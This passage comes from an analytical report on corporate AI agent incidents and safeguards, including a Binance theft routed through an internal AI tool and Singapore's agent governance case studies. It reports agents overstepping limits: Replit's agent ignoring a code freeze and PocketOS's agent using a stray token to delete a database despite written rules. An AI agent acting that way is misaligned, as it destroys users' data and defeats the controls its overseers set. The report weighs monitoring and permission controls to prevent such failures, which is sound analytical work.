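Amazon has described a similar case in its retail business, in which an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (Fortune, 2026). Even an agent that can only read and write text can therefore contribute to an outage if employees with more access follow its advice.

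### A hijacked tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they lured another engineer into a fake job interview, where he downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems of two more engineers.

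The attackers also found a token that let them deploy programs, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. The first transfers took four minutes. Binance noticed abnormal movements and suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had given themselves permission to move funds outside the normal withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first.

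Neither Constantin nor Radar Digital explains what the AI tool could do, so it may not have been a full agent. Binance's findings are also preliminary. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the use of the victim's own AI was new and that the other steps needed no AI model. The conventional weaknesses listed include an overly broad permission to deploy programs.

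### Which safeguard would have helped?

The table gives a judgment for each failure and each safeguard. Judgments marked with an asterisk are inferences. The other five are based on what a company involved said caused the failure or on a fix it made.

| Failure | Prototype validation | Validation at industrialisation | Monitoring | Human checkpoint | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
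| Replit | Might have exposed the fault* | Probably would have exposed the access to live data* | Too slow* | Would have prevented it if software had enforced it* | Would have prevented it |
| Amazon's Kiro | Unlikely to help* | Might have exposed the misconfigured role* | Might have shortened the outage* | Probably would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |
| Meta | Might have exposed the unapproved posting* | Probably would have exposed it* | Might have shortened the leak* | Would have prevented it if someone had tested the advice | Would have prevented the post* |
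| PocketOS | Unlikely to help* | Might have exposed the token* | Too slow* | Probably would have prevented it* | Would have prevented it |
| Binance | Unlikely to help* | Might have exposed the route through the AI tool* | Might have stopped the attack before the theft* | Might have blocked the malicious program* | Probably would have limited it* |

Narrower permissions look like the most effective safeguard, since they would probably have prevented or limited all five failures. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, because an excessive permission is easy to identify after an agent has misused it. To find it beforehand, PocketOS would have had to check every token in every file its agent could read. Companies may also prefer to blame a setting rather than the agent. Amazon, for example, sells Kiro, and blaming misconfigured access is better for sales than blaming the agent's judgment.

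Written instructions failed to restrain two agents. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show its changes before making them, and PocketOS's agent had rules against running certain destructive commands unless someone requested them. Both cases support IMDA's preference for limits that software enforces.

How much monitoring could help depended on how early a warning sign appeared. At PocketOS, Crane responded in ten minutes, but the deletion took nine seconds. Only a check before each action could have helped, for instance by blocking the agent when it took a token from an unrelated file. At Binance, the attackers used the AI tool nine days before the theft. An alert when one engineer's computer reached two others through that tool might have given the company more than a week to respond.

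Prototype validation looks weakest because most of these failures depended on live permissions that a sandbox would not have. It might have revealed that Replit's agent could ignore a code freeze, but a single trial could easily have missed this if the agent usually obeyed.

The ability to undo an action did more than any other safeguard to limit the two database losses, though it isn't in the table. Lemkin's rollback worked, and Railway recovered PocketOS's data after Crane had restored a three-month-old backup. Binance couldn't reverse its transfers, but about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen assets, had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

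### Would the proposal have tracked these agents?

The proposal to track only the most important agents depends on companies being able to rank the dangerous ones high in advance. Replit's agent would have ranked high because it could change live data. Kiro should also have ranked near the top because of its role in the live system, but its owners didn't realise how much access it had.

The other two agents would probably have ranked low, because PocketOS's was doing a routine job in a test environment and Meta's was answering a technical question. A ranking based on the credentials an agent could reach would have moved PocketOS's agent to the top, but not Meta's, which had no special access to the exposed data. Its answer became dangerous only because an employee with more access acted on it. Binance's tool is impossible to rank without knowing what it could do.

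However, monitoring the agent would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the deletion was too fast. A low rank would have done more harm if it had also led the company to skip searching for stray credentials before launch. These cases therefore support thorough validation of every agent more strongly than they support continuous monitoring of every agent.

### What companies report doing

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework includes more than ten case studies of companies and agencies using agents. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) lists PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google among the companies involved. Several of the practices would have been relevant to the failures above.

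GovTech first limited its coding agents to its own staff and low-risk systems, and used that period to test its guardrails by attacking the system. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary, adds that GovTech fixed early technical problems and reduced the mental load on the people approving actions. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would have done much less damage in this phase, as long as no stray credentials gave the agents access to more important systems.

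Tencent's engineers use an agent called CodeBuddy that can plan, write, test and deploy code. By default, a person must approve file edits, system commands, network requests and the use of outside tools. The software explains complex commands in plain English. Automated monitoring also sends suspicious commands to a person, even if the user has approved them in advance.

PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a network request, so Tencent's default settings would have stopped the request and asked for approval. A plain explanation that the command would delete a storage volume might have alerted the engineer, but the engineer might not have read it, since most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

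Workday uses agents to screen job candidates and schedule interviews. It tells people who deal with these agents that they are using AI and shows them the agent's reasoning. This is good practice, but the Meta employee also knew that the advice came from a bot and followed it anyway.

Rajah & Tann's summary gives no failure rate for any of these systems, before or after the controls. It calls the case studies "successful real-world implementations", but the head of the firm's technology practice contributed to the update. Dayos's figure, that its agent handles 60% of IT tickets by itself, measures how much work the agent does, not how often it makes mistakes. The case studies are useful evidence that companies can run these controls alongside ordinary work, but they can't show how many failures the controls prevent.

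Tencent could measure part of this with little effort by planting dangerous-looking commands, as Anthropic did, and comparing how often engineers refuse them with and without the plain-English explanations.

### Failures and successes that stay private

The five failures are not a representative sample of agent failures. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs, journalists uncovered the ones at Amazon and Meta, and a theft of $6.3 billion was too large to hide. A company that restores a deleted database may never disclose the failure. None of these accounts includes the number of tasks that similar agents completed safely, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate.

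The publicly reported cases also tend to be sudden failures rather than slow ones. A missing database is obvious, but an agent that pays 0.1% of invoices wrongly may go unnoticed for months. Monitoring is most useful against slow failures, so news reports probably make it look less valuable than it is. Four of the five cases involve software engineers or their tools, and the fifth, at Meta, began with a technical question. None involves an agent that pays suppliers or ranks job applicants.

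The company case studies have the opposite bias. Baker McKenzie notes that the companies and agencies contributed them, and an organisation has little reason to volunteer an example of its controls failing.

Neither group of cases includes a comparison between companies that monitor every agent and companies that monitor only a few. A fair one-year trial would need about 430 companies in each group if 10% of those monitoring only a few agents had a serious agent failure each year and monitoring every agent cut that to 5%. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

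Even then, counting reported failures would not be enough. Companies that monitor every agent will find a larger share of their failures, so they could report more failures than other companies while having fewer. An outside auditor would have to look for failures the same way in both groups, for example by checking the same number of randomly chosen runs at each company.
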